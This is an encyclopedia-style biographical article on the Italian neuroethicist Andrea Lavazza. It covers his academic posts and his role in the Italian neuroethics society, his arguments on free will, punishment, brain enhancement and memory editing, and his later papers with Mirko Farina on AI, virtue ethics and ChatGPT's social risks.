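# Andrea Lavazza: the career of an Italian neuroethicist who came to write on AI

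## Who is Andrea Lavazza, and what posts has Lavazza held?

Andrea Lavazza is an Italian moral philosopher who works mainly in neuroethics, the study of the ethical questions that brain science raises and of what brain science shows about moral thought. He is an associate professor of moral philosophy at Pegaso University, a distance-learning university in Naples, and has been a research fellow at a centre in Arezzo, Tuscany, since at least 2012. Neater, a group of laboratories at Pegaso, lists his subjects in its staff profile *Andrea Lavazza* as free will, human enhancement, the manipulation of memory, brain organoids (small cultures of human brain cells grown from stem cells) and neurotechnologies, with the ethics of artificial intelligence as a more recent interest.

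Two terms from general philosophy, free will and moral status, come up throughout this work. Free will is the control over their choices that people are usually thought to need in order to be responsible for them. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Most people would say that a dog has moral status and a stone does not.

### What neuroethics is

The word "neuroethics" dates from the end of the last century. The field is usually said to have begun at a 2002 conference in San Francisco, *Neuroethics: Mapping the Field*, as Lavazza and De Caro (2013) recount in *Neuroetica*. (Mario De Caro is a philosopher at Roma Tre University and a frequent co-author of Lavazza's.) The American philosopher Adina Roskies divided it into two branches. The ethics of neuroscience asks what researchers and doctors may do to brains, such as whether anyone should develop a drug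 that erases painful memories, or whether police who scan a terrorism suspect's brain for signs of lying are forcing the suspect to self-incriminate. The neuroscience of ethics studies how moral judgement arises in the brain. UniSR's *Neuroethics* (2026), an introduction from San Raffaele University in Milan, still defines the field by these two branches.

Eric Racine, another theorist of the discipline, prefers four divisions, which Lavazza and De Caro illustrate with examples. Research neuroethics covers cases such as a scientist finding an unexpected anomaly in a volunteer's scan. Clinical neuroethics deals with patients, such as people with Parkinson's disease whose treatment relieves their symptoms but makes them compulsive gamblers. Public and cultural neuroethics examines what it means to have a psychiatric disorder, now that medicine treats depression, once seen as a condition of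 life, as an organic illness. Theoretical neuroethics covers questions such as how justified it is to identify the mind with the brain.

Much of this already belonged to bioethics or moral philosophy, and Lavazza and De Caro concede that a critic could call the new label useless or misleading. They respond by giving neuroethics its own subject, which is what human beings learn about themselves, mainly through neuroscience. They call this a new kind of anthropology. Nobody can prescribe or forbid a discovery about how the mind works, as bioethics can hope to do with a technique, because once people know about the discovery, it changes how they see themselves, and law and politics change as a result. The proposal gives the field a reason to exist, but Lavazza and De Caro also include genetics, psychology and the social sciences, which makes the field so wide that it is hard to say where neuroethics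 stops and the philosophy of mind begins.

Their main example is a study of 96 prisoners in the United States. Just before release, the prisoners did tests that required them to decide quickly and hold back impulsive responses, while a scanner measured activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region associated with the control of movement and behaviour. Over the next four years, the police rearrested those with the lowest activity most often, even after the researchers accounted for age, drug use and psychopathic traits. Lavazza and De Caro caution that caffeine, poor circulation, lack of interest in the task and long practice can also lower activity in the region. A habit of giving in to impulse might also gradually cause the low activity, rather than result from it.

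If the deficit comes first, though, and the person did nothing to cause it, blame weakens. Lavazza and De Caro think such a person should get treatment rather than punishment, with the caveat that a purely cerebral explanation of behaviour may not be the whole story. Their conclusion conflicts with a picture of human beings in which the legal order depends on guilt, a picture they do not want to abandon. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars contrasted the "manifest image", in which people act for reasons, with the "scientific image" of the same people as physical systems. Lavazza and De Caro think present evidence does not justify an uncritical move from the first to the second. They also cite Kant, who separated the study of what nature makes of human beings from the study of what human beings, as free agents, make of themselves. In their view, brain science is eroding that separation.

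Lavazza has never treated the definition of neuroethics as settled. He called its nature an open question in the newspaper article *Etica e comportamenti. Ma e sempre colpa del cervello* (2014). Eleven years later, in a review of a book by the philosopher Joshua May, he still described a young discipline with blurred boundaries (Lavazza, 2025, in *Neuroethics*).

### Arezzo, Pavia, Milan and Naples

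The only reliable public record of Lavazza's education is the word "Masters", with no subject or university, in *Andrea Lavazza*, his profile on the researcher directory Loop. His career can first be traced in Arezzo, where he was at the Centro Universitario Internazionale by May 2012. That date comes from *Andrea Lavazza*, an author page kept by Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsibility in innovation, and his 2013 article with De Caro lists the same affiliation. The centre is a research institution, called the International University Center in English in Argumenta's journal biography, *Andrea Lavazza*. He later became a senior research fellow, and the Loop profile still lists the Arezzo post alongside the one at Pegaso.

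Besides his fellowship, Lavazza has taught at the University of Pavia. Global Solutions Initiative's undated biography, *Andrea Lavazza*, describes him as adjunct professor of neuroethics there. In Italy, an adjunct teaches a course on contract and has no permanent chair. His papers list the Pavia affiliation in 2020, 2021 and early 2024, but they don't show exactly when the post began or ended.

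Lavazza's teaching at the University of Milan is better documented, because the university publishes its courses. Its *Neuroethics* page lists him as lecturer for a 40-hour course in English in 2022/23, and he taught it again in autumn 2024. The 2024 syllabus covers cognitive enhancement (improving the mental abilities of healthy people with drugs, brain stimulation or devices), free will, consciousness and its disorders, brain organoids, neuromarketing and gene editing. The recommended books are *Neuroethics* by the philosopher Neil Levy and *Neuroetica*, an Italian volume that Lavazza edited with Vittorio Sironi, a historian of medical thought. The syllabus does not list artificial intelligence, although Lavazza had already published on ChatGPT by then.

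Lavazza moved to Pegaso some time between June 2024 and July 2025. The programme of SINe's *Mind Matters* (2024), a neuroethics conference in Rome, lists him under Arezzo, while his review of May's book, dated 6 July 2025, gives his affiliation as Pegaso. The Pegaso post is the first university post above adjunct level that any of his biographies mention.

At Pegaso he directs the laboratory TechEthicsObs, the Observatory for the Ethics of New Technologies. Neater's *TechEthicsObs* gives the laboratory's address as viale Sarca in Milan, although the university's seat is in Naples, and lists eleven colleagues beside the director. Artificial intelligence comes first among its priority areas, ahead of the biomedical sciences and the environment. The observatory also aims to inform citizens and policymakers and to make tools for public and private bodies, so its remit is much wider than that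 of the Milan neuroethics course.

### The Italian neuroethics society

*Andrea Lavazza*, a short biography on the Italian neuroscience site BrainFactor, credits Lavazza with helping to introduce neuroethics in Italy. The conference record supports this claim, though biographies of this kind tend to flatter their subjects.

The first Italian meeting on neuroscience and society took place in 2009, according to *Opening Remarks* (2025) by Federico Gustavo Pizzetti of the University of Milan, president of the Italian neuroethics society, SINe. Lavazza organised an annual conference at the University of Padua with Giuseppe Sartori, the university's professor of neuropsychology. The two also edited a 2011 collection on neuroethics and free will, which the philosopher Francesca Minerva cites in an article for international readers, *Neuroetica, a Look at the Development of the Italian Debate on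 Neuroethics* (2013).

The fifth conference, *Neuroetica: nascita di una disciplina* ("Neuroethics: birth of a discipline"), ran from 8 to 10 May 2013. Fondazione Bassetti, which had supported the series from the beginning, sponsored the live video stream and published a report. The first day covered social neuroscience, with talks on empathy, implicit racism and brain science in the courts. On the second day the organisers tried a new format, in which pairs of speakers debated a single question. John Bickle, of Mississippi State University, debated naturalism with De Caro. Jesse Prinz, of the City University of New York, and Giorgio Vallortigara, of Trento, debated whether morality and basic knowledge are innate. Levy and the Milan philosopher Roberto Mordacci debated enhancement. Around twenty young researchers presented posters, and Lavazza sat on the jury that judged them, along with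 Roskies, De Caro, Sartori and the Pisa scientist Pietro Pietrini.

The society was launched on the third day, when Roskies lectured on the history of the field and Lavazza chaired the closing round table. The formal founding followed early that summer. Information Philosopher, a reference site on free will, lists Lavazza as one of the founders. The first president was Alberto Oliverio of the Sapienza University of Rome, who chaired SINe at its first congress, in Padua in May 2014, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Neuroethics Conference* (2014). Lavazza and Sartori again served on the scientific committee, and the American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga gave the main lecture.

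He has stayed closely involved in running the society ever since. When it gave its philosophy medal to Patricia Churchland, an American philosopher who seeks the basis of morality in the brain, Lavazza was listed to give the speech in her honour, according to the programme from SINe (2023). He also chaired a session at the society's meeting in Milan in November 2025, according to the programme from University of Milano-Bicocca (2025). Thanking the society's officers at a 2025 conference in Munich, Pizzetti called Lavazza its treasurer and "real 'deus ex machina'". That conference, the first that SINe organised with the International Neuroethics Society, was about the brain and artificial intelligence.

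None of the biographies names a journal that Lavazza edits or an editorial board to which he belongs.

### Books, journalism and the size of the output

His editing is easier to document in books, such as the 168-page *Frontiers in Neuroethics* (2016). Its theoretical half covers consciousness, the traditional separation of mind from body, and, in a chapter by Marco Fasoli, how digital technologies affect people's habits of thought. The empirical half includes work on moral decisions under deep brain stimulation and on responsibility for actions during a REM sleep disorder.

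In his own chapter, Lavazza again argues for neuroethics as anthropology, then tests the idea on the case of Oscar, a Swedish vegan activist who developed Alzheimer's disease and entered a care home. One day Oscar received meatballs in tomato sauce by accident. He liked them very much and refused vegetables from then on. The ethics committee decided to respect his new preference. Lavazza thinks this was probably a mistake, because Oscar had made definite moral choices while he was well, and giving him meat was not the best way to respect the person who had made them. He acknowledges that there is much to discuss.

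The case depends on whether Oscar chose to refuse vegetables, in the sense of weighing the decision. Michele Borri raises that question without settling it in *Frontiers in Neuroethics* (2017), a review of the volume. He suggests that Aristotle's practical wisdom, the skill of applying general principles to unforeseen situations, might serve better here than a theory. He also doubts Lavazza's use of Kant, who sharply divided reason from emotion, because brain researchers find the two entangled. Borri wonders whether Lavazza would do better to draw on Hume. The objection only partly succeeds, because Lavazza and De Caro (2013) took from Kant a way of dividing up the study of human beings, which someone can use without accepting Kant's account of moral motivation.

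Lavazza also writes for readers outside universities, and the BrainFactor biography calls him a scientific journalist as well as a scholar. In the spring of 2014, the Italian Catholic daily *Avvenire* published his portrait of Evandro Agazzi, a philosopher of science then nearly eighty, and the article on neuroethics. The latter explains why seeing inside the skull creates dilemmas, such as what to decide about the end of life when only an instrument can detect faint consciousness in a patient. IAI's *Andrea Lavazza* lists him as an author for the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British publisher of popular philosophy. He also speaks in public. Fondazione Bassetti has recordings of online debates about Covid-19 vaccines from 2020 and 2021, and of an evening in February 2024 on Neuralink, the company that makes brain implants.

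Lavazza has published extensively, but the available counts are not exact. According to the Argumenta biography, Lavazza has written 12 books and over 100 articles in peer-reviewed journals. Pegaso University's repository page, *Lavazza, Andrea*, listed 118 items in July 2026, up from 101 two months earlier. Some of the additions were works from 2025, so the total rises when older works are catalogued as well as when new ones are written. At least one article, on free will, is listed twice. The works range from Italian abortion law to the influence of gut bacteria on behaviour, with several papers on organoids and fewer on chatbots.

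## What has Lavazza argued about the mind, free will and changing the brain?

Lavazza's main contribution to the philosophy of mind is *Contemporary Dualism: A Defense*, a collection he edited with the philosopher Howard Robinson. The philosophy websites PhilArchive and PhilPeople date it to 2013 and 2016, respectively. Dualism is the view that mind and body are different kinds of thing, while materialism, now the orthodox view, holds that everything is physical. The contributors aim to show that nobody can carry materialism through consistently and that dualism is at least a respectable alternative. They defend dualism about what exists, a stronger claim than that we need two vocabularies to describe one physical world.

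Lavazza's own papers do not claim that the mind is immaterial, and none of the arguments below requires it to be. In 2009 he and De Caro attacked the belief that science is about to reduce the whole mind to the electrochemistry of the brain, but one can reject that belief without thinking that the mind is immaterial. In *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016), Lavazza accepts that mental life requires a brain. He also notes that psychology has seriously weakened the idea of a single conscious self in charge of behaviour, which a traditional believer in the soul would be unlikely to welcome. In *Operationalizing and Measuring (a Kind of) Free Will (and Responsibility)* (2015), Lavazza and Silvia Inglese, who works in geriatric medicine at a Milan hospital, adopt explanatory pluralism, the view that psychology and neuroscience can correct each other without either replacing the other.

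### Libet's experiments

In 2010 Lavazza, De Caro and Giuseppe Sartori published *Siamo davvero liberi?* ("Are we really free?"), which Information Philosopher describes as a study of how neuroscience affects free will, and moral responsibility in particular. Much of the debate about neuroscience and free will goes back to an experiment that the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet published in 1983.

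Libet asked volunteers to move their right wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note on a large clock the moment when they decided to. One set of electrodes recorded the muscle contracting. Another, on the scalp, recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of a few microvolts that comes before voluntary movements and is weak or absent before involuntary ones. In Libet's own summary, quoted in *Free Will as a Paradox*, the potential began 550 milliseconds before the movement. People became aware of their intention 350 to 400 milliseconds after that, or about 200 milliseconds before the wrist moved. (Lavazza gives the gap between potential and awareness as 350 milliseconds in 2016 but as 500 in 2015 and 2017. The larger figure does not fit Libet's numbers, though the argument works the same way with either.)

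The brain seems to start the action before the person has decided on it. Libet kept a small role for the conscious will, because about 150 milliseconds remained in which a person could veto the movement. Later researchers found that brain activity precedes vetoes too. Others extended Libet's original result, including one team that recorded 256 neurons in a motor area and predicted a coming movement with over 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the volunteers were aware of deciding.

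Lavazza accepts that the measurements are fairly reliable but questions what they mean. He relies most on a model by the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger, in which brain activity drifts up and down at random and a movement follows when it crosses a threshold. If an experimenter lines up many recordings by the moment of movement and averages them, a gradual rise appears beforehand, even though no decision caused it. In the model, the decision occurs when the activity crosses the threshold, much later than Libet supposed.

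A second experiment leaves some room for control. Volunteers earned points by pressing a button with one foot before a red light came on. They won 66.5% of the time when the light came on at random, but 31% when a computer used their readiness potentials to predict their movements and trigger the light. Warning them about the computer did not help. They could still cancel a movement that the brain had begun to prepare, as long as the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle moved.

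Lavazza concedes that neither result restores full conscious control, and that nobody knows where the decision to cancel comes from. He also argues that bending a wrist is trivial, whereas the decisions for which we hold people responsible can take hours or years. In *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon*, Lavazza (2019) similarly objects that experiments on automatic behaviour cover a narrow range of what people do. In *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a commentary on Lavazza's article, the Brazilian neuroscientist Alvaro Dias (2016) predicts instead that better sensors will forecast decisions so successfully that the debate over whether consciousness starts them will disappear. That would weaken a theory on which every free act begins in consciousness, but Lavazza was already moving away from such a theory.

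### Free will as a measurable capacity

Lavazza (2017), in *A Pragmatic and Empirical Approach to Free Will*, starts from the standard conditions that a free person could have done otherwise, controls the choice, and responds to reasons. Someone who rolls a die to decide whom to marry fails the third condition, even if the "I do" is voluntary. Lavazza adds that the choice must not be instantaneous, because motives we have had no time to weigh may drive a snap decision. The person should also know, at least roughly, what psychologists have found about priming, the influence of unnoticed cues, in order to guard against it. His example of a free act is a politician carefully choosing each word in reply to an unexpected question on a delicate subject.

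The fifth condition is odd because, taken strictly, it implies that people who have never heard of priming are less free than psychology students. Lavazza probably means it as a way to become freer, since he attributes free will to nearly everyone by default.

Lavazza then treats free will as a capacity, a repertoire of general skills that a person can use without conscious control from moment to moment. He means the skills psychologists call executive functions, such as planning, holding back a response, keeping attention on a task and changing course when circumstances change. Psychologists already have tests for these, so Lavazza and Inglese propose combining the tests into an index called the "Decisional Quotient", modelled on IQ. Each test result, corrected for age and education, becomes a score from 0 (below the cut-off) to 4 (average or better).

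Anna and Bruno are two invented people who take seven tests. Anna scores 4 on six of them and 3 on the other. Bruno scores 4 on both reasoning tests, 3 on working memory and on sorting coloured shapes, and 2 on switching between numbers and letters. He scores 1 on the Stroop test, in which he must name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. He scores 0 on the Wisconsin card test because he keeps sorting by a rule that has stopped working. His average of about 2.4 looks adequate, but under Lavazza and Inglese's rule, a mixed profile that includes scores of 0 or 1 counts as a severely limited capacity, at least in some areas.

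Suppose a stranger shoves each of them in a bar. Both know that hitting back would be wrong and can explain why. Anna resists the impulse, but Bruno finds that much harder and struggles to stop once he starts hitting. In Lavazza's terms, Anna is freer, and if Bruno hits the stranger, the court has a reason to help him regain control before it considers punishing him.

The index has practical problems, some of which Lavazza and Inglese point out. Courts want to know what state Bruno was in at the moment of the blow, but a test in a quiet room months later measures something more general. A defendant also has a motive to do badly. Brain scans would be harder to fake, but no one can reliably map brain activity to performance, and Lavazza and Inglese doubt that this is possible even in principle. The index also gives everyone who is average or better the top score, so it is good at finding deficits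 but poor at telling healthy people apart, even though Lavazza wants to treat freedom as a matter of degree.

A deeper objection is that the index measures self-control and doesn't answer the old question of whether people have free will. If the past and the laws of nature fixed everything Anna would ever do, they fixed her high scores too. Lavazza imagines this objection coming from Sam Harris, an American author who regards free will as an illusion and would say that the index measures "something else".

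Lavazza has two replies to determinism, and they are in tension. In 2017 he tries to weaken it with the help of the philosopher Jenann Ismael. On this account, the basic laws of physics relate states of the whole world and run equally well in both directions of time, so they no more make the past produce our actions than they make our actions produce the past. Causes appear only when someone intervenes in a part of the world. But even if this is right, it does not follow that a person could have acted differently given the same past and the same laws. In 2015, writing with Inglese, he is more candid. It seems to them that compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, cannot withstand its philosophical critics. They therefore set aside the metaphysical problem and look for a notion of free will that courts can use.

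The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, a leading compatibilist, thinks nothing is lost by this. In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, Dennett (2017) calls Lavazza's essay a series of "friendly amendments" to his own view and holds that responsibility needs only practical free will. He objects to one point, Lavazza's claim that control over an action requires some awareness of it, however brief. Dennett imagines a factory worker who handcuffs herself to levers that will pull her hands clear of a press. She keeps her hands safe on purpose, although she made the decision weeks ago and no longer thinks about it. The example is evidence against Lavazza's claim about awareness, though it fits Lavazza's idea of capacity.

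Harris's objection holds on the metaphysics, and Lavazza partly admits it. A court could learn from the scores that Anna was better able than Bruno to stop herself, but not that she deserves to suffer if she didn't.

### Punishing people who are not free

Lavazza and Luca Sammicheli take up that problem in an essay, "If we are not free, can we be punished?", from which Information Philosopher translates a passage. They report that it seems foolish to punish someone whose brain left no possibility of wanting to act otherwise, and that many researchers now believe all of us are always in that position. They ask, but leave open, whether it is time to give up retributive punishment and use simple safety measures for people we would call dangerous rather than guilty. Writing with Inglese, Lavazza answers that courts should use better evidence to decide who should be punished and who needs help,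 rather than pardoning offenders wholesale or merely quarantining them.

The quarantine model comes from Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher who denies that anyone has the free will needed to deserve punishment. We think it right to confine people with a dangerous infection to protect others, even though they have done nothing wrong. Pereboom argues that the same right of defence allows the state to detain dangerous offenders, provided that it restricts them no more than necessary, treats them well and tries to rehabilitate them. Gregg Caruso, another American philosopher, extended the model to prevention. *Crime, Public Health, and Inhumane Objectivity* (Elzein, 2025) lists policies from Caruso's work, including reducing poverty, treating mental illness early and paying for education in prisons.

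Lavazza has criticised the quarantine model in three papers with co-authors, among them Mirko Farina and Sergei Levin. In 2021 they examined its analogy with medicine. Doctors quarantine people who may have caught a disease and isolate those who certainly have it, so a convicted murderer resembles a patient in isolation, and quarantine would better fit a suspect awaiting trial. Medical quarantine also relies on goodwill. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, Toronto placed 13,374 people in quarantine and found only 27 who did not comply, a level of cooperation nobody would expect from robbers. These corrections are fair, but they weaken the model only to a limited extent. Pereboom needs only the principle that we may confine a blameless person who is dangerous, and that principle still holds if we replace "quarantine" with "isolation" throughout his argument.

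The objections of 2023 are more serious. The model bases the length of detention entirely on the danger a person still poses, so it requires accurate predictions. Doctors can test for a virus or wait out the incubation period. Parole boards have nothing comparable, and one widely used commercial program has proved no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Lavazza and his co-authors borrow an example from the legal scholar Denise Meyerson. If 300 of 400 offenders will commit new crimes, a state that detains them all locks up 100 people who would have harmed nobody. Retributivists also struggle to decide on the right sentence, but they do not have to predict whether the offender will commit new crimes.

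Lavazza and his co-authors also raise an objection that applies even if the predictions are good. They imagine Lora, who is over 45, has a steady job, a family and no criminal record, and hates only one person, her mother. She knows that the state detains only dangerous people and that she will threaten no one once her mother is dead, so she kills her. Under the model, the state has no grounds to hold Lora beyond a few days of tests, and knowing this was part of the reason she killed. The objection extends an earlier one by the philosopher Saul Smilansky. The 2021 paper gives the real case of Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect who in 2004 killed the air traffic controller he blamed for a crash in which his family died. Kaloyev served a short sentence, became a deputy minister in his home region and did not offend again.

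Pereboom and Caruso had already answered versions of these points from other critics. On prediction, they reply that monitoring can often replace detention, and Caruso would require the state to prove regularly that a detainee is still dangerous. They disagree about people like Lora. Pereboom thinks such cases are extremely rare but accepts fines and short prison terms as a deterrent. Caruso rejects these penalties because they would be punishment, and accepts only the deterrence that results from detaining dangerous people.

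Pereboom's answer gives up the analogy, since nobody fines a patient for catching cholera, and a few months in prison may not deter a murderer. Caruso's answer is consistent, but it lets Lora go free. How much this matters depends on how many cases like Lora's there are, which a few striking examples cannot establish. Still, the two objections of 2023 together show that the state detains harmless people if it cannot predict who is dangerous, and has to release some murderers almost at once if it can.

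In *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model*, Farina, Lavazza and Levin (2024) add objections about offenders' rights, "genetic justice" and how the model can accommodate people who respond to reasons. They say these objections are not conclusive. Elzein offers a way to meet the last one: a person can take responsibility, in the sense of committing to make amends and do better, without deserving to suffer, as parents expect of a child who forgot to feed the hamster. Caruso has not discussed Lavazza's papers in as much detail as some others. His *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model* replies to six critics of his book on punishment, but not to Lavazza.

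### Brain stimulation and inequality

If free will depends on executive functions, improving those functions should improve free will, and Lavazza has written about several ways of changing healthy brains. One is transcranial direct current stimulation, which sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers still dispute how well it works, but amateur and professional athletes have tried it. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lavazza's ethical concerns arise because the technique is easy to use, acts at once and can't be detected by others. Someone who uses it before a race or an entrance exam may therefore gain an advantage without rivals knowing.

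Lavazza frames the choice of remedy as "prohibition or compensation". Prohibition looks weak on his own description, because officials cannot enforce a ban on something they cannot detect. Compensation would accept the practice and make up for the disadvantage of those who go without. An earlier paper, from 2017, in the Unipegaso repository concerns "indirect interventions of the state" against the inequality that brain stimulation might cause. A third remedy is disclosure. In 2016 Lavazza and the philosopher Mirko Garasic argued that people competing for selection have moral and social reasons to acknowledge using cognitive enhancers. Disclosure would require less state action, but it depends on the honesty of people who benefit from hiding their use.

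Lavazza does not oppose enhancement as such. He and the Brazilian philosopher Murilo Vilaça have complained that the debate is stuck in lists of pros and cons, with the risks stated too vaguely to weigh.

### Editing memory

Changing memories raises a different worry, because memory is a large part of what makes someone the same person over time. Lavazza distinguishes between identity, or whether the person who comes out of the treatment is still the one who went in, and authenticity, or whether that person's later feelings and choices are really their own. Both concerns arise in a 2019 paper on editing memories to make people behave better. In the introduction to the same journal issue, he and the philosopher Massimo Reichlin warn that using biotechnology to improve people morally could take away some of their freedom and impose a standard idea of what a good person is. A man who has become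 kinder because someone removed the memories that made him bitter has not become kind through his own efforts, and may not be able to say why he values kindness.

Most writers think patients should decide whether to forget painful memories. Lavazza argued in 2015 that social interests can sometimes outweigh that choice. The two could conflict if, for example, a victim wanted to forget an assault before testifying about it.

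In "Memory Modulation for Warfighters", a 2025 paper listed on PhilPeople, Lavazza considers veterans and active-duty soldiers who have post-traumatic stress disorder or moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something one believes to be wrong. Conventional treatments have had limited success. Newer options include propranolol, a heart drug that may weaken a memory's emotional force; magnetic stimulation of the brain; and optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons.

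Such treatments could ease the burden of a memory without deleting it, so they threaten identity less. Authenticity is harder to protect in cases of moral injury. A veteran who panics at the sound of fireworks is reacting to a danger that has passed, and loses little if the panic goes away. But a soldier who feels guilty about killing a civilian may be judging the act correctly. If that soldier is still on active duty, dulling the guilt could also make it easier to kill again.

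## How did Lavazza come to write on AI, and what part did Mirko Farina play?

Lavazza's first papers on AI overlap with his work on the authority of experts during the Covid-19 pandemic and on where a person's mind ends. He worked on all three subjects with Mirko Farina, a philosopher and cognitive scientist.

Farina took his doctorate at Macquarie University in Australia. He was already defending a version of the extended mind thesis as a student, according to his profile on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The thesis claims that tools outside the body can literally be part of a person's mind. He then taught philosophy and computer science at Innopolis University in Tatarstan, Russia, and ran its Human-Machine Interaction Lab from 2022, according to IAI. An editor's biography from The Portobello Bookshop lists his later post as a professorship at the Institute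 for Digital Economy and Artificial Systems, a joint venture of Xiamen University in China and Moscow State University.

### Experts in the pandemic

The partnership probably began in 2020. Plaudit, a site where researchers endorse each other's work, lists two papers on Covid-19 among Lavazza's titles from that year, without naming co-authors. One is on the limits of experts' authority in a democracy and the other is on the policies of Italy and Sweden. Farina and Lavazza certainly published together in 2021, on contact-tracing apps and on vaccines for marginalised groups, and began criticising the quarantine model that year.

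In 2022 Lavazza, Farina and Pietro Pietrini examined two recommendations that biomedical experts had made within their own field but most people did not accept. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, one concerned herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that a virus stops spreading, and the other restricted disabled people's access to ventilators. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people will die before a country reaches herd immunity, but needs more than epidemiology to judge whether that number is acceptable.

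In 2024 Farina and Lavazza followed this with two edited collections, *Philosophy, Expertise, and the Myth of Neutrality* for Routledge and, with Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher of knowledge, *Expertise: Philosophical Perspectives* for Oxford University Press. The Oxford volume covers general questions, such as who decides who the experts are, whether we should always defer to them and whether they must be unbiased. In the Routledge volume, the editors argue for an account of expertise that is tied to context and action, and that includes an expert's values, intellectual virtues and moral qualities as well as knowledge. They want such an account because governments call on experts in emergencies to advise or even to decide, and the experts' recommendations affect the whole of society. For example, an adviser who recommends closing schools has weighed children's education against infections,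 whether or not she mentions it.

The view's weak point is the difficulty of telling who has the right values. We can check an expert's forecasts against what happened, but there is no agreed test of moral character, and people who dislike some advice could dismiss the adviser as lacking virtue. A modest version of the view is that experts should state the values behind a recommendation, so that politicians and voters can accept the facts and reject the priorities. This avoids much of the problem. Lavazza was still arguing for "value-oriented expertise" in 2025, in a commentary on biomedical research that PhilPeople lists.

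### The notebook and the mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis in 1998. Their best-known example, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) retells, is a person with Alzheimer's disease who writes things down in a notebook and looks them up when needed. The notebook does for this person what biological memory does for others, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of the person's mind. According to the summary in *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research, a tool qualifies only if it is reliably available, consistently used and integrated with what the brain does.

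Critics reply that a mind can depend heavily on a notebook without the notebook being part of it, as a cook depends on an oven. On this "embedded" view, the mind stays in the head and uses its surroundings. An experiment to decide between the two views is hard to devise, since both predict that the person will forget things if they lose the notebook.

Farina and Lavazza acknowledged this stalemate in 2022 and suggested that the distinction might matter more to ethics than to metaphysics. They argued that the extended view has better moral consequences. If someone steals the notebook, for example, the act is theft on the embedded view but closer to assault on the extended view, which gives a reason to protect the owner more strongly.

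Cassinadri (2022), in *Moral Reasons Not to Posit Extended Cognitive Systems*, criticised four of Lavazza and Farina's arguments, including those from "better protection" and "better treatment". Lavazza and Farina published a short reply the same year, in which they kept their view, and a later article listed on PhilPeople criticised two arguments of this kind. The critics have the stronger position, because a legislature could punish the theft of a disabled person's notebook severely without deciding where the mind ends, and a belief isn't true just because it would have good effects.

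The order of the papers is easier to establish than whether these two subjects led Lavazza to AI. The strands overlapped, and Lavazza and Farina cite their own work across them. Farina's lab says on the Innopolis University website that it studies thinking spread across people and machines and wants to apply that approach to the challenges of AI, so his interest in AI plausibly grew out of his work on the mind. For Lavazza, the only evidence is the order of the papers. The order of names does not settle who took the lead either, since Farina comes first on three of their early papers on AI and Lavazza on a fourth, a 2023 article on decision-making that PhilArchive lists.

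### AI and the virtues

Farina wrote the earliest of these papers with Petr Zhdanov, Artur Karimov and Lavazza (Farina, Zhdanov and colleagues, 2022). *AI and society* accepted it in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it online that year. It is often dated 2024, when it appeared in a printed issue.

They begin with a case from software engineering, on which Farina had co-written conference papers. In "puzzle driven development", programmers leave markers in the code wherever work remains unfinished, and a machine-learning system turns the markers into tasks and ranks them, which used to be a project manager's job. The concern is that once an economy runs on software of this kind, switching it off would cause a collapse, so people would have to keep it running even if it destroyed many jobs. A tool for ranking programmers' tasks is weak evidence for a claim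 about whole economies, though the concern does not depend on that example.

Their discussion of robot companions is more original. A human friend sometimes comforts us, sometimes corrects us and sometimes argues back, and knows when to do which. They thought that designers would have to choose one of these styles for a robot, and that the robot could not change it unless someone reprogrammed it. A lonely person might then come to prefer a machine that always agrees over a friend who criticises, and so lose the habit of honesty that friendship requires. Chatbots can now change style and argue back if the user asks them to, but the temptation to prefer one that always agrees remains.

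The authors use virtue ethics to guide the use of AI, judging conduct by the character it expresses and forms rather than by rules or results. On this view, simulating rape on a robot is wrong because the person who does it is cultivating a vice, even though nobody suffers and we seem to have no duties to the machine. In another example, a robot looks after a depressed old woman with mild diabetes. A robot that follows a rule against sugar, or one that maximises her health, will never let her have a pastry. A wise carer would allow one now and then, and the authors suggest that a robot could learn to adjust the number to her health and mood.

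The pastry example does not separate the theories very well. Someone who judges by results can count the woman's pleasure as a result, and the authors concede that the other approaches might reach the same answer. The robot example separates them better, because virtue ethics can explain why the act is wrong without having to show that the user will go on to hurt someone.

The authors draw on the pandemic papers near the end, citing three of them and calling themselves "responsibilists", meaning that they hold individuals largely responsible for becoming virtuous. They add that nobody can flourish alone. They close by worrying that people freed from work and need might become sad and ill because machines leave them nothing to do.

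### ChatGPT and creativity

Farina and Lavazza (2023) submitted *ChatGPT in society* on 23 December 2022, just over three weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the journal published it the following June. The paper surveys the problems that large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language, might cause if many people used them. Farina and Lavazza expect many benefits but say that society should watch the risks before the damage spreads.

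A danger they call the "expertise effect" connects the survey to their earlier work. An LLM can present an oversimplified or false claim in the tone of a competent scientist, and readers may take the tone as proof of knowledge. One of them had asked ChatGPT for Garry Kasparov's best chess game and got an answer that missed important material and included some that did not exist. They also fear that someone could use an LLM to flood the web with similar political comments and create the appearance of a majority. On this point they cite their 2021 article on experts and democracy.

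They report an experiment by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues that shows how convincing the imitation can be. The researchers trained GPT-3, an earlier model, on the works of Daniel Dennett, then asked both the model and Dennett ten philosophical questions. Participants had to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five. Experts on Dennett picked correctly only 51% of the time, and ordinary participants did barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

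Farina and Lavazza's most careful argument concerns free speech. One reason to protect speech is that individuals have a right to express their thoughts. This does not apply to LLMs, which they believe have no thoughts to express. The other reason is that knowledge is scattered through society and any contribution may help. On this second view, speech is protected for the sake of listeners, so the protection could cover what an LLM produces even though the LLM has no rights. This also suggests, although Farina and Lavazza do not draw it out, that the protection should weaken where the output is likely to mislead people.

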